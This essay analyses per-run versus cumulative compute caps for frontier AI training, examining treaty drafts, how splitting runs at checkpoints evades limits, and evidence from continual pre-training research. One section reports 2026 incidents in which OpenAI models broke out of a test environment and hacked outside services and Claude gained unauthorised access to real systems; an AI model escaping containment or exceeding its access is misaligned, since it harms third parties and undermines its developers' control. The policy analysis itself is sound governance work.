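# Per-run and cumulative compute caps for frontier AI training

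## What a training compute cap limits

A training compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Proposals for a pause on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, often take this form because computation is one of the few ingredients of a model that a regulator can count. A cap must specify which computation counts toward the limit, since two laws with the same limit can allow quite different models. A per-run cap applies to each training run separately, while a cumulative cap applies to all the computation behind a model, including any used for earlier models from which the developer built it.

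### Counting computation

Current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed scheme for combining them with an input to produce an output. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for hard limits on AI computation, describes such systems as "mostly an enormous set of inscrutable numbers". Training sets these numbers automatically. A computer runs a piece of data through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating the process an enormous number of times. For a language model, the data is mostly text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

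A checkpoint is a copy of a model's parameters saved during training. A developer can load it a day or a year later and continue training from there.

Developers usually train a model in phases. Pre-training exposes the network to a huge and varied body of data. Post-training then adapts it for use, for instance by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) or by reinforcement learning (training on scores for the model's own attempts at a task). Post-training used to take relatively little compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute typically and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Developers have since started using much more compute for reinforcement learning, so those percentages are best treated as describing 2024.

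Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed in training, each a single addition or multiplication of the kind that AI chips perform. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, which measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, which would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

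A simple formula gives a good first estimate of the training compute of a language model:

C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens processed during training, including repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter takes roughly four more. The formula ignores some smaller costs.

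For a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, C = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy about 5,300 A100s for a week at full rated speed, which real training never reaches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. MIRI estimates that two models openly released in 2025 used more compute than this, with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

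### Why a pause would limit compute

The people who propose these caps are worried about what models can do, and MIRI's staff write that they would ideally limit capabilities directly. But a developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and by then any dangerous model already exists.

A finished model is hard to contain. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. The weights are files, about one terabyte for the largest open models, and one state could hardly prove to another that it had deleted every copy. If Barnett is right, a rule has to take effect before training starts, so it has to use a quantity that can be known by then.

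A developer chooses the number of parameters and training tokens in advance, and can use the formula above to calculate how much compute the run will need. A developer who plans with reasonable care is therefore unlikely to exceed a compute cap by accident, though nobody could promise the same for a limit on capabilities.

Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle. Large training runs need thousands of specialised and expensive chips, and Heim and Koessler note that a company renting out those chips could verify how much computation a customer has used without learning the customer's trade secrets. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which surveys the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, finds that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying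 them. Another problem, which matters for cumulative caps, is that a count of chips and hours shows how much computation took place in a building but not which model it was used for.

The last reason is that compute roughly tracks capability. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as pre-training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high enough limit doesn't affect small developers and hobbyists.

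Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, because better data or algorithms can produce a more capable model from less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly capable models unless governments also lowered it or slowed research into these improvements.

### One model, two counts

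Suppose a government sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and a developer wants to train the 30-billion-parameter model from the calculation above on 10 trillion tokens. Doing this in a single run takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which exceeds the limit whether the cap is per-run or cumulative.

Suppose the developer instead stops after 5 trillion tokens, at 9 × 10^23 FLOP, saves a checkpoint with the settings needed to resume exactly where it left off, and declares the run finished. The following week, it starts a second run from that checkpoint on the remaining 5 trillion tokens, using another 9 × 10^23 FLOP. The final model is the same as the one a single run would have produced, with the same data and total compute.

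Under a per-run cap, both runs are lawful, since each stays a tenth below the limit. A cumulative cap also counts the 9 × 10^23 FLOP already used to train the model, which leaves 10^23 FLOP for the second run. That is enough for about 560 billion more tokens, so the developer must stop a little over halfway through its data.

A drafter could keep the per-run cap and define a run so that the two halves count as one, though how well that definition works depends on how developers train in practice. A per-run cap is also easier to enforce. An inspector needs to know only the planned size of the current run, whereas a cumulative cap also requires the checkpoint's history, which may go back years and involve other companies.

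### What the existing proposals limit

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four include compute thresholds, which the paper divides into "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, and "regulated" ones, above which it requires a licence or monitoring. The strict limits on training compute span a thousandfold range, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The paper does not specify whether each number applies to a run or to a model, so readers would need to check the wording of the proposals.

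*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft treaty, proposes the clearest and lowest cap. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and cap post-training at 10^23 FLOP. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, keeps the same structure in his 2026 paper but does not specify the number.

The others are harder to interpret. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) aim to stop training runs beyond a critical threshold, which sounds like a per-run cap. But they also describe a mechanism in which secure chips issue receipts for their work, so that an auditor could trace a model back to its random starting point and add up all the computation that contributed to it, which would be a cumulative count. It is also unclear whether their figure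 of 10^25 is a strict limit. They mention it as an example of a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny", but a later paper by Koopmanschap and Barten lists it as a strict limit.

Aguirre's wording also leaves unclear whether the cap applies to a model or a run. *Keep the Future Human* calls for a hard cap on the computation "that goes into a neural network", which fits a model better. But in its example of how the United States might begin, the government asks companies to cease any new "training runs" that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. A developer with a checkpoint at 9 × 10^26 FLOP could read that example as permission to double the model's total compute with a new run.

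Koopmanschap and Barten take their fourth set of figures from *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, which they list at 10^27 FLOP. That plan and Aguirre's also limit computing speed, which is a different instrument. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, includes two older prohibitions. Tolga Bilge's draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would ban development outright above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 plan by Miotti and Akash Wasil would allow only a single international institution to develop models above 10^24 FLOP, which amounts to a ban for everyone else.

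| Proposal | Prohibition (FLOP) | What the number attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | Each training run |
| Barnett | No number given | Each training run |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^24, outside one international institution | A model, in the summary by Scholefield and colleagues |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25, as an example | Unclear: the stated aim concerns runs, one mechanism adds up a model's whole history |
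| Bilge | 2.5 × 10^25 | "Development", in the summary by Scholefield and colleagues; run or model unclear |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | Unclear: a neural network in the argument, new training runs in the example |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | Total training compute, in the listing by Koopmanschap and Barten; run or model unclear |

The vagueness may have a fairly innocent explanation. When a developer pre-trains a model in one long run and adds a little post-training, the run and the model have nearly the same total compute, so it hardly matters which word a drafter uses. The difference grows when a ban gives developers a reason to split training into several runs.

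### Reporting thresholds and prohibitions

The table omits several well-known compute thresholds because they don't prohibit any training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. Executive Order 14110, issued in the United States in 2023, required companies to report on models above 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such rules, lists the European threshold as in force and the American one as revoked. Scholefield and colleagues also list 10^24, from Robert Trager and others, and 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI, as points where regulation would begin.

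The European rule is cumulative. Its recital 111 counts the computation used in pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning together. Heim and Koessler objected to this and would count only pre-training, because the scaling laws describe pre-training compute, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and under a cumulative rule regulators would have to measure again every time someone fine-tuned the model.

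Those are good reasons if the threshold serves as what Heim and Koessler call an "initial filter", picking out models for a closer look. They argue that compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures a developer must take, because it is too crude a measure of risk. A pause written as a compute cap relies much more heavily on that measure. Its defenders can answer that a closer look comes too late if training the model is itself the danger, but I think this will persuade only people who already accept that premise. Scher and colleagues would soften the cap's effect by letting the treaty's technical body authorise exceptions, for instance for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

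The two uses also differ in how much measurement error is acceptable. Heim and Koessler write that the exact method of measuring compute is not critical because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, compute doubles every six months, so if a developer undercounts by a factor of two under a reporting rule, its models come under the rule about six months late. The regulator can ask for the missing paperwork afterwards.

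Imprecise compute counts are tolerable while training compute keeps growing, but a prohibition stops that growth. Developers who want the best lawful model will train up to the limit and stay there, so small counting errors will determine which of the many models near the limit are allowed. A model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training is lawful under a limit of 10^24 if post-training does not count. If post-training counts and adds 14%, the total is 1.08 × 10^24, which exceeds the limit. In the example of the divided run, counting only the larger run gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP, while counting all the model's training gives exactly twice that, 1.8 × 10^24.

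## Writing a cap on each training run

A developer can get around a simple per-run cap by stopping at a checkpoint and starting a new run from it. The most detailed treaty draft on the subject still applies its limits to individual runs, and the case for doing so is stronger than this loophole suggests.

### The case for limiting runs

A training run happens at a known place and time, and the developer must decide its size before it begins. Officials can therefore approve it in advance, attend it and stop it. The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on all of this. It would require a government to report each large run before it starts, along with the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. It would also require inspectors from the United States and China to be present at the site and approve the run in writing.

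Attending a run is practical because runs near the limit can be short. Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 10,000 in a little over a day. With 100,000 chips it would take less than three hours. On the largest clusters, enforcement therefore depends almost entirely on approval beforehand, because an unlawful run would probably finish before anyone could discover and interrupt it.

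A per-run cap has the advantage that a developer can follow it without knowing a checkpoint's history. For many existing models, nobody outside the original developer knows how much compute went into them. When Scher and colleagues plotted the training compute of notable recent models, they had confident estimates for only some, because developers had published so little. A small company that downloads an open model of unknown origin can still comply with a per-run cap by counting its own chips and hours.

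The remaining argument for a per-run cap is that training itself can be dangerous. A model may acquire a dangerous ability partway through training, and during reinforcement learning a model often acts as it trains, for instance by writing and executing code. Capping the size of a run limits how much a model can change before people stop and examine it. On this view, splitting one long run into ten short ones with the same total compute is safer, provided that somebody carefully tests the model after each run and can refuse to allow the next.

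### Pauses that companies have carried out

AI companies' self-imposed pauses in the summer of 2026 fit this argument fairly well. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

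When OpenAI published that statement on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many workloads involving Astra, its next model, were also on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence about whether the large run would be safe. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune.

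OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later. If size had been the criterion, the small runs would have come first. OpenAI's stated condition for restarting the large run was that new safety and security requirements were in place.

Anthropic defined its pause even more narrowly. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes to a misconfigured evaluation environment run by another company. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests of them. For several weeks it also stopped using "higher-risk"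 reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks. This implies that the same models could keep training in other environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement. Some high-risk environments were still out of use, pending manual review or better monitoring tools, according to OODA Loop's news summary, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*.

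Both companies defined their pauses by particular runs and kinds of training, rather than by the total computation behind a model, because the danger came from what a model might do during the run. A model's compute history is little guide to whether its sandbox is secure. This supports regulating individual runs.

It gives less support to measuring those runs in FLOP, because a small reinforcement learning run with internet access could be more dangerous in this respect than a large pre-training run on text. The companies also had a different aim from the people who propose compute caps. A government that wants to hold capabilities down for years has to care whether compute accumulates in a model, but the companies wanted a few weeks to improve their safeguards before training the same models further, so this didn't matter to them.

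### How the MIRI draft defines a run

Scher and colleagues have that longer aim, since their treaty might have to last for decades. Article II of their draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" using gradient-based or other learning methods. Gradient-based methods are the usual way of adjusting parameters to reduce error. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large hyperparameter searches, in which a developer trains many versions of a model with different settings to see which settings work best.

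The draft defines post-training as "a training run executed after a model's pre-training". It also counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, which matters mainly for models already over the limit.

Article IV then applies three thresholds:

| Size of the run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training run above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
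| Above 10^22 FLOP, within those limits | Lawful with advance reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Lawful without oversight or approval |

The lower limit on post-training makes the draft harder to evade than a cap of 10^24 FLOP alone. In the earlier example, a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model in two halves of 9 × 10^23 FLOP. If pre-training ended with the first half, the second half counts as post-training and uses nine times the compute allowed for it.

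The developer could answer that pre-training was not over. Article II says pre-training comes before any adaptation to particular tasks or domains, and the second half uses the same broad data as the first. But Article II also calls pre-training "the training run", in the singular, that initially optimises the parameters, so an inspector could add the halves together and refuse the total of 1.8 × 10^24. The developer avoids this only if the inspector accepts that one model can have two pre-training runs, each with its own allowance.

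Post-training is easier to divide. A developer could pre-train a model with 9.9 × 10^23 FLOP and then carry out ten post-training runs of 9.9 × 10^22 each. Every run is under its limit, but the ten together add 9.9 × 10^23, which brings the model's total to 1.98 × 10^24. On 1,000 H100s, the ten runs would take less than 12 days. An eleventh run would also be lawful, because none of the draft's fifteen articles adds up the compute of successive runs. The closest provision treats the many trial trainings in a hyperparameter search as a single run, but it applies to versions of a model that a developer compares, not to stages that build on each other.

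The drafters probably did not intend this result. In their notes on Article II, Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as limits on "the total operations used to train an AI", which is a cumulative measure. They say the post-training limit is meant to prevent large modifications of older models, and ten modifications in a row can add up to a large one. In its summary of the treaty, MIRI says people may post-train those models "up to" the post-training threshold, which sounds like one allowance for each model.

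International lawyers interpret treaties in light of their object and purpose, so these passages might persuade a court. But the draft leaves disputes to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. If one of them stood to gain from the generous reading, the other could hardly get a ruling against it, so an explicit rule would be more useful here than persuasive commentary.

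The omission is slightly surprising, because the drafters anticipated splitting elsewhere. Article V forbids governments from breaking up groups of chips so that they fall below the size that requires monitoring. Article VIII restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds. This restriction might apply to a laboratory that invented a new technique for training in slices, but saving a checkpoint and reloading it is routine and requires no research.

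### What stands in the way of ten runs

Ten post-training runs just under 10^23 would each exceed 10^22, so each would need its own report and two written approvals. An inspector from either country could refuse or demand changes. The treaty's technical body could ask for a checkpoint at any point and test the finished models. If it found worrying capabilities, it could order a pause to a whole "class of training runs", which would presumably include the rest of the series. It could also propose lower thresholds, and in an emergency its head could change them for thirty days without waiting for the Council's approval.

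These powers are substantial, but the draft contains no instruction to refuse a run because of the runs before it. An inspector who received a fourth application to train the same model in a month would probably ask why, but inspectors would have to judge for themselves whether to refuse it. American and Chinese inspectors might well judge each other's companies more strictly than their own. If a country copied the clause into domestic law, a company could also ask a court to overturn the refusal of a run that met every written limit.

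A developer can also avoid the approvals by splitting the work into smaller runs. About a hundred runs just under 10^22 FLOP add up to the same 10^24, and Article IV allows each of them without reporting or approval. On 1,000 H100s, each would take less than three hours. The draft provides for continuous monitoring of how large groups of chips are used, so inspectors might well notice the pattern, although split workloads are hard to detect. Even if they did, each run would be lawful on a literal reading of the draft.

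### Adding up runs within a period

One way to close the gap is to add up the compute from all of a developer's training runs within a fixed period and apply the limit to the total. American banks follow a similar rule when they report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Under Treasury regulations, a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, totals more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank can therefore apply the rule using a single day's records.

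A one-day period would be useless for training, because a developer could start a second run the next day. If the period is a year, it should be the twelve months before each run, not a calendar year. Otherwise a developer could use 9 × 10^23 FLOP in December and the same again in January.

Even then, a developer could spread training over several years, giving a model just under 10^24 FLOP each year, or about 5 × 10^24 over five years. The cap would limit how quickly a model accumulates training compute rather than the total. That may be acceptable for a short pause, and it is still a severe restriction by recent standards, since the compute of the largest runs has been growing about fourfold a year. But in a pause lasting decades, the total would eventually become large.

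The law must also specify which runs to add up. If the sum includes all of a developer's runs, a company that trains two unrelated models of 9 × 10^23 FLOP in the same year breaks the law, although neither model comes close to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That rule is a compute budget for the company rather than a cap on each run. If the sum includes only runs on the same model, officials must know which checkpoint each run started from, so they need some of the history that a per-run cap was supposed to make unnecessary, though only a year of it.

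Two nuclear treaties show where grouping by time does work. Under the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their numerical limits, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test any nuclear weapon underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. The treaty did not limit the combined yield of several tests. There was little need for such a limit, because the treaty aimed to hinder the development of larger warheads, and testing ten small devices is a poor substitute for testing one large one.

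The 1976 Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty covered explosions for civil engineering, such as digging canals, where engineers might want to fire a row of charges almost at once. It kept the 150-kiloton limit on each explosion and added a limit of 1,500 kilotons for a group. Explosions formed a group if each followed the last within five seconds and if lines of up to 40 kilometres could connect their sites. A group could exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side could identify and measure each explosion in it.

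A drafter could borrow that last condition and allow a model a higher combined compute total when inspectors have attended every run. The five-second rule transfers less well, because a training run can start from the previous run's parameters, while nuclear explosions don't build on each other. A checkpoint is the same after five seconds or five years, so any choice of period for grouping runs will be somewhat arbitrary.

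### Treating a common plan as one run

A drafter could instead ask whether the developer planned the runs together. Similarly, federal banking law makes it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid the reporting requirement, and the offence can cover transactions on several days and at several banks. The customer's purpose links these transactions, as the one-day period does in the ordinary rule.

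For AI training, such a rule would catch the two halves of the 30-billion-parameter model, however long the developer waited between them. The evidence might be quite good, because the MIRI draft requires the developer to hand over its code and data before each run, and an inspector could see that the second run started at the exact point in the data where the first stopped. The rule would not count two unrelated models together, which is an improvement on adding up all of a company's runs.

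The rule fails when there was no plan. A developer may train a model to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, find that it is unusually good, and decide some months later to continue. The developer didn't intend to evade the cap, but the result is the same 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP model. There is also no common plan when one company releases a model openly and another continues training it. The rule also gives developers a reason not to write their plans down.

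Proving a purpose also takes time, and the delay matters more for a pause than for a bank report, because the model will already exist if an investigation concludes a year later that two runs were really one. A drafter could reduce the delay by presuming a common plan whenever one run starts from another's weights, and requiring the developer to prove otherwise before the second run. But if developers could rarely prove this, the presumption would decide nearly every case, and the drafter might as well count the two runs as one whenever the second starts from the first's weights.

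### Counting a run as the continuation of an earlier one

Under such a rule, any run that starts from an earlier run's weights counts as a continuation of it. Officials establish which checkpoint the new run starts from and add the compute used to produce that checkpoint to the new run's total. They do not have to investigate anyone's intentions or choose a time period.

The arithmetic shows what happens to the per-run cap. Let C1 be the compute of a run that starts from random parameters, C2 the compute of a run that continues from its checkpoint, and so on. Let Sn be the legal size of the nth run, including what it continues. Then:

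S1 = C1

S2 = S1 + C2 = C1 + C2

Sn = S(n−1) + Cn = C1 + C2 + … + Cn

The legal size of each run is therefore the sum of all the training in the chain that led to it. A law that prohibits any run with Sn above 10^24 is still written in terms of runs, but it sets the same limit as a cumulative cap on the same chain. The ten post-training runs in the earlier example would no longer be legal, because the first would already bring the total to about 1.09 × 10^24.

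To work, the rule has to count each run together with every earlier run in its chain. If it counted only the run immediately before, a developer could easily evade it by training for 9 × 10^23 FLOP, carrying out a trivial run of 10^18, and then training for another 9 × 10^23. The last run would count only with the trivial one, for a total barely above 9 × 10^23. A rule that looked back two steps could be evaded with two trivial runs.

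The following cases compare the three rules under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. In each case, both runs use 9 × 10^23.

| Case | One-year total for each developer | Common plan | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer splits one planned run, with a week between the halves | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A developer decides after 18 months to train a good model further | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
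| A second company continues another company's open model | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| A developer trains two unrelated models in one year | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed |

If the purpose is to stop anyone from producing a model with more than 10^24 FLOP of training, only the continuation rule gives the right answer in all four cases. This assumes that training in stages works about as well as training in one run. If staged training works much worse, the rule would prohibit some fairly harmless models.

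The rule also restricts ordinary users of AI. Someone who wants to fine-tune a model already trained with 9.99 × 10^23 FLOP has only 10^21 left, and a model at the limit could not be trained further, even to correct a fault. A drafter may therefore want to exempt small additions. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, proposed such an exemption for the American reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because the executive order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. They would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that figure because fine-tuning that reaches 14.4% of the initial compute improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, roughly 2%.

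Such exemptions can bring the splitting problem back. Suppose a model has 8 × 10^23 FLOP of pre-training, so that the 15% allowance is 1.2 × 10^23. If the allowance applies to each fine-tuning run separately, ten runs of 1.1 × 10^23 would add 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP without any of it counting toward the cap, and the model would end at 1.9 × 10^24. The exemption is safe only if the allowance applies to the total of all fine-tuning the model has ever received.

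Under California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a model the bill already covered would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. Fine-tuning with less computation would have produced a derivative of the original. A drafter who borrowed this approach would have to specify whether two fine-tuning runs of 2 × 10^25 operations each count as one run of 4 × 10^25.

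Under a continuation rule, an inspector approving a run needs a reliable compute total for the checkpoint the run starts from. If another company trained that checkpoint, the total has to come from that company's records. The rule still omits some of the computation behind a model. For example, when one model writes the training data for another, no weights pass between them, so the count for the second model's first run starts at zero.

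## Whether training in stages adds up to one large run

Adding up a model's successive runs makes sense only if each run builds on the one before. If ten successive runs left a model only slightly better than the first run did, developers would gain little by splitting their training, and a per-run cap would limit capabilities without a cumulative cap. If ten runs achieve nearly as much as one run ten times as large, a per-run cap mostly adds delays and paperwork. Researchers have tested this on models with up to ten billion parameters. The gains from each stage generally add up, but restarting training can lose some of them, especially if the data or the size of the model changes.

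### What resuming involves

A computer can continue a run exactly where it stopped if the developer has saved the parameters and everything else that affects the next step. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Common training methods such as AdamW also keep two running averages for every parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and use both to calculate how far to move that parameter. The developer must save these averages, called the optimizer state, along with a record of which data the run has already used and the current learning rate, which scales every adjustment.

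With all of this saved, dividing a run does not change the result, as with the two halves of the 30-billion-parameter model. Developers change the learning rate over a run according to a schedule, and continuing is harder once the first run has completed it. The usual schedule raises the learning rate quickly at the start, then lowers it along a cosine curve, typically to a tenth of its peak. Large steps early on help the model find a good region of parameter values, and small steps at the end let it settle there.

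*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) confirmed an earlier finding that a cosine learning-rate schedule works best only if its length matches the length of the run. A developer who wants to continue training afterwards can keep the low final learning rate, but the model then improves slowly. Raising the rate again, known as re-warming, makes the model's errors jump, and the model takes a while to recover.

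They tested a schedule that avoids the problem by keeping the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowering it only in a short final phase, the cooldown. In a model with 210 million parameters, this matched the cosine schedule almost exactly. A model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.26 across standard benchmarks with the cosine schedule and 46.23 with the better of two cooldowns. A short test with eight billion parameters also showed no difference. To continue such a run, the developer returns to the checkpoint from just before the cooldown and continues at the constant rate. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025), which considers extending schedules to between 1.5 and 4 times their original length, finds only small benefits from adapting the length of the cooldown, so the developer hardly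 needs to retune anything.

A per-run cap is therefore weakest against a developer who plans from the start to get around it. That developer can use a constant learning rate, save the optimizer state and lose nothing between runs. The losses mainly affect people who continue training a model that someone else considered finished. They often lack the optimizer state, because public releases usually contain only the parameters.

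Cooldowns can waste some compute when training is split into stages. If a developer uses 10% of each stage's compute for a cooldown and then resumes from the checkpoint before it, the final model gets no benefit from the earlier cooldowns. Over ten equal stages, the nine unused cooldowns take up 9% of the total compute. The developer can avoid this by skipping every cooldown except the last.

Skipping cooldowns would make inspections less informative, however. Hägele and colleagues found that a model's errors fall sharply during the cooldown and that some benchmark scores rise. An inspector who tests a checkpoint between two runs may therefore see a weaker model than a short additional run would produce. The safety case for short runs depends on these tests, so the inspector would have to require a cooldown before each test and allow compute for it.

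### Two runs compared with one

In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) made nearly the comparison that a drafter needs. They trained one model on 300 billion tokens from the Pile and then on 300 billion from SlimPajama. They trained another from scratch on the same total of 600 billion tokens, with the two datasets mixed together. They then measured each model's loss, the standard measure of prediction error, on text from both datasets.

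With 10 billion parameters, the results were as follows (lower is better):

| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on SlimPajama | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run only | 1.75 | 2.24 | 1.99 |
| Two runs, no replay | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Two runs, 5% replay | 1.79 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| One run on both datasets | 1.72 | 2.02 | 1.87 |

Without further precautions, the model learned the new data in the second run at the expense of the old, and the average did not improve. Replay, which mixes some of the earlier data into the later run, largely solved this. 5% replay was enough to bring the average within 0.02 of the single run. The gap was also 0.02 in a model with 405 million parameters.

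A bigger change in the training data requires more replay. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on the Pile and then on 200 billion tokens of German, the smaller model's loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56. With 25% replay, it rose only to 2.33, and the average loss across both datasets equalled that of a single run.

Scores on individual benchmarks can differ substantially even when the gap in average loss is small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the 10-billion-parameter model trained in two runs with replay scored 28.8%, while the model trained in a single run scored 37.8%. Their averages across all 13 benchmarks were close, at 47.7 and 48.0. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the MMLU difference is due to the limited amount of training data, and they report that another group later used their techniques without doing worse on MMLU.

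Part of the increase in loss comes from re-warming the learning rate and not from the new data. When the researchers re-warmed a model and continued training on the Pile, its loss rose by 0.1 at first and did not recover quickly. They then tried a constant learning rate on three successive runs of 100 billion tokens, all from the same dataset, and discarded the optimizer state at each boundary. The loss jumped at every restart but recovered immediately, with negligible forgetting. Of their tests, this is the closest to a run that a developer has split for legal reasons, and the splitting did almost no harm.

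The evidence is limited. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 4% of the illustrative limit. Most of the experiments had only two stages, and the researchers ran each of them once.

### When the first run was very long

Developers now train many models on far more data than the most efficient amount for their size, because a small, heavily trained model is cheap to run afterwards. Such a model may have less to gain from another stage. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, investigated this with more than 450 runs on models of 15 million to a billion parameters. In some experiments they trained a model on general web text and then on computer code or mathematics. In others they kept the same data but enlarged the model. A single formula fitted the results well:

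L = A × D1^(−α1) × D2^(−α2 + α3 log D1) + E

L is the loss after the second stage, D1 and D2 are the numbers of tokens in the first and second stages, and E is the loss that would remain however long training lasted. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their data. The exponent on D2 determines how quickly the second stage reduces the loss. It moves closer to zero as D1 grows, so a model with a longer first stage starts the second one with a lower loss but improves more slowly. Liew and Kato call this saturation.

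The effect is visible in models that Liew and Kato enlarged from half a billion to a billion parameters. After 148 billion tokens of second-stage training, models first trained on 74 billion tokens had a loss 0.008 lower than those first trained on 9 billion. After 258 billion second-stage tokens, the advantage had shrunk to 0.004. The formula implies that the models with the shorter first stage would eventually reach a lower loss, but Liew and Kato found no clear case of this in their experiments.

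Saturation is a weaker defence of per-run caps than it may appear, because it concerns second stages in which the data or the model has changed. Where neither changes, Liew and Kato expect the loss to depend simply on the total number of tokens:

L = A × (D1 + D2)^(−α) + E

This formula gives the same result wherever one stage ends and the next begins. They expect this but did not set out to test it, though it fits the three-run experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. A developer who splits a run to stay below a cap would normally continue with the same model and data mixture, so saturation should matter little.

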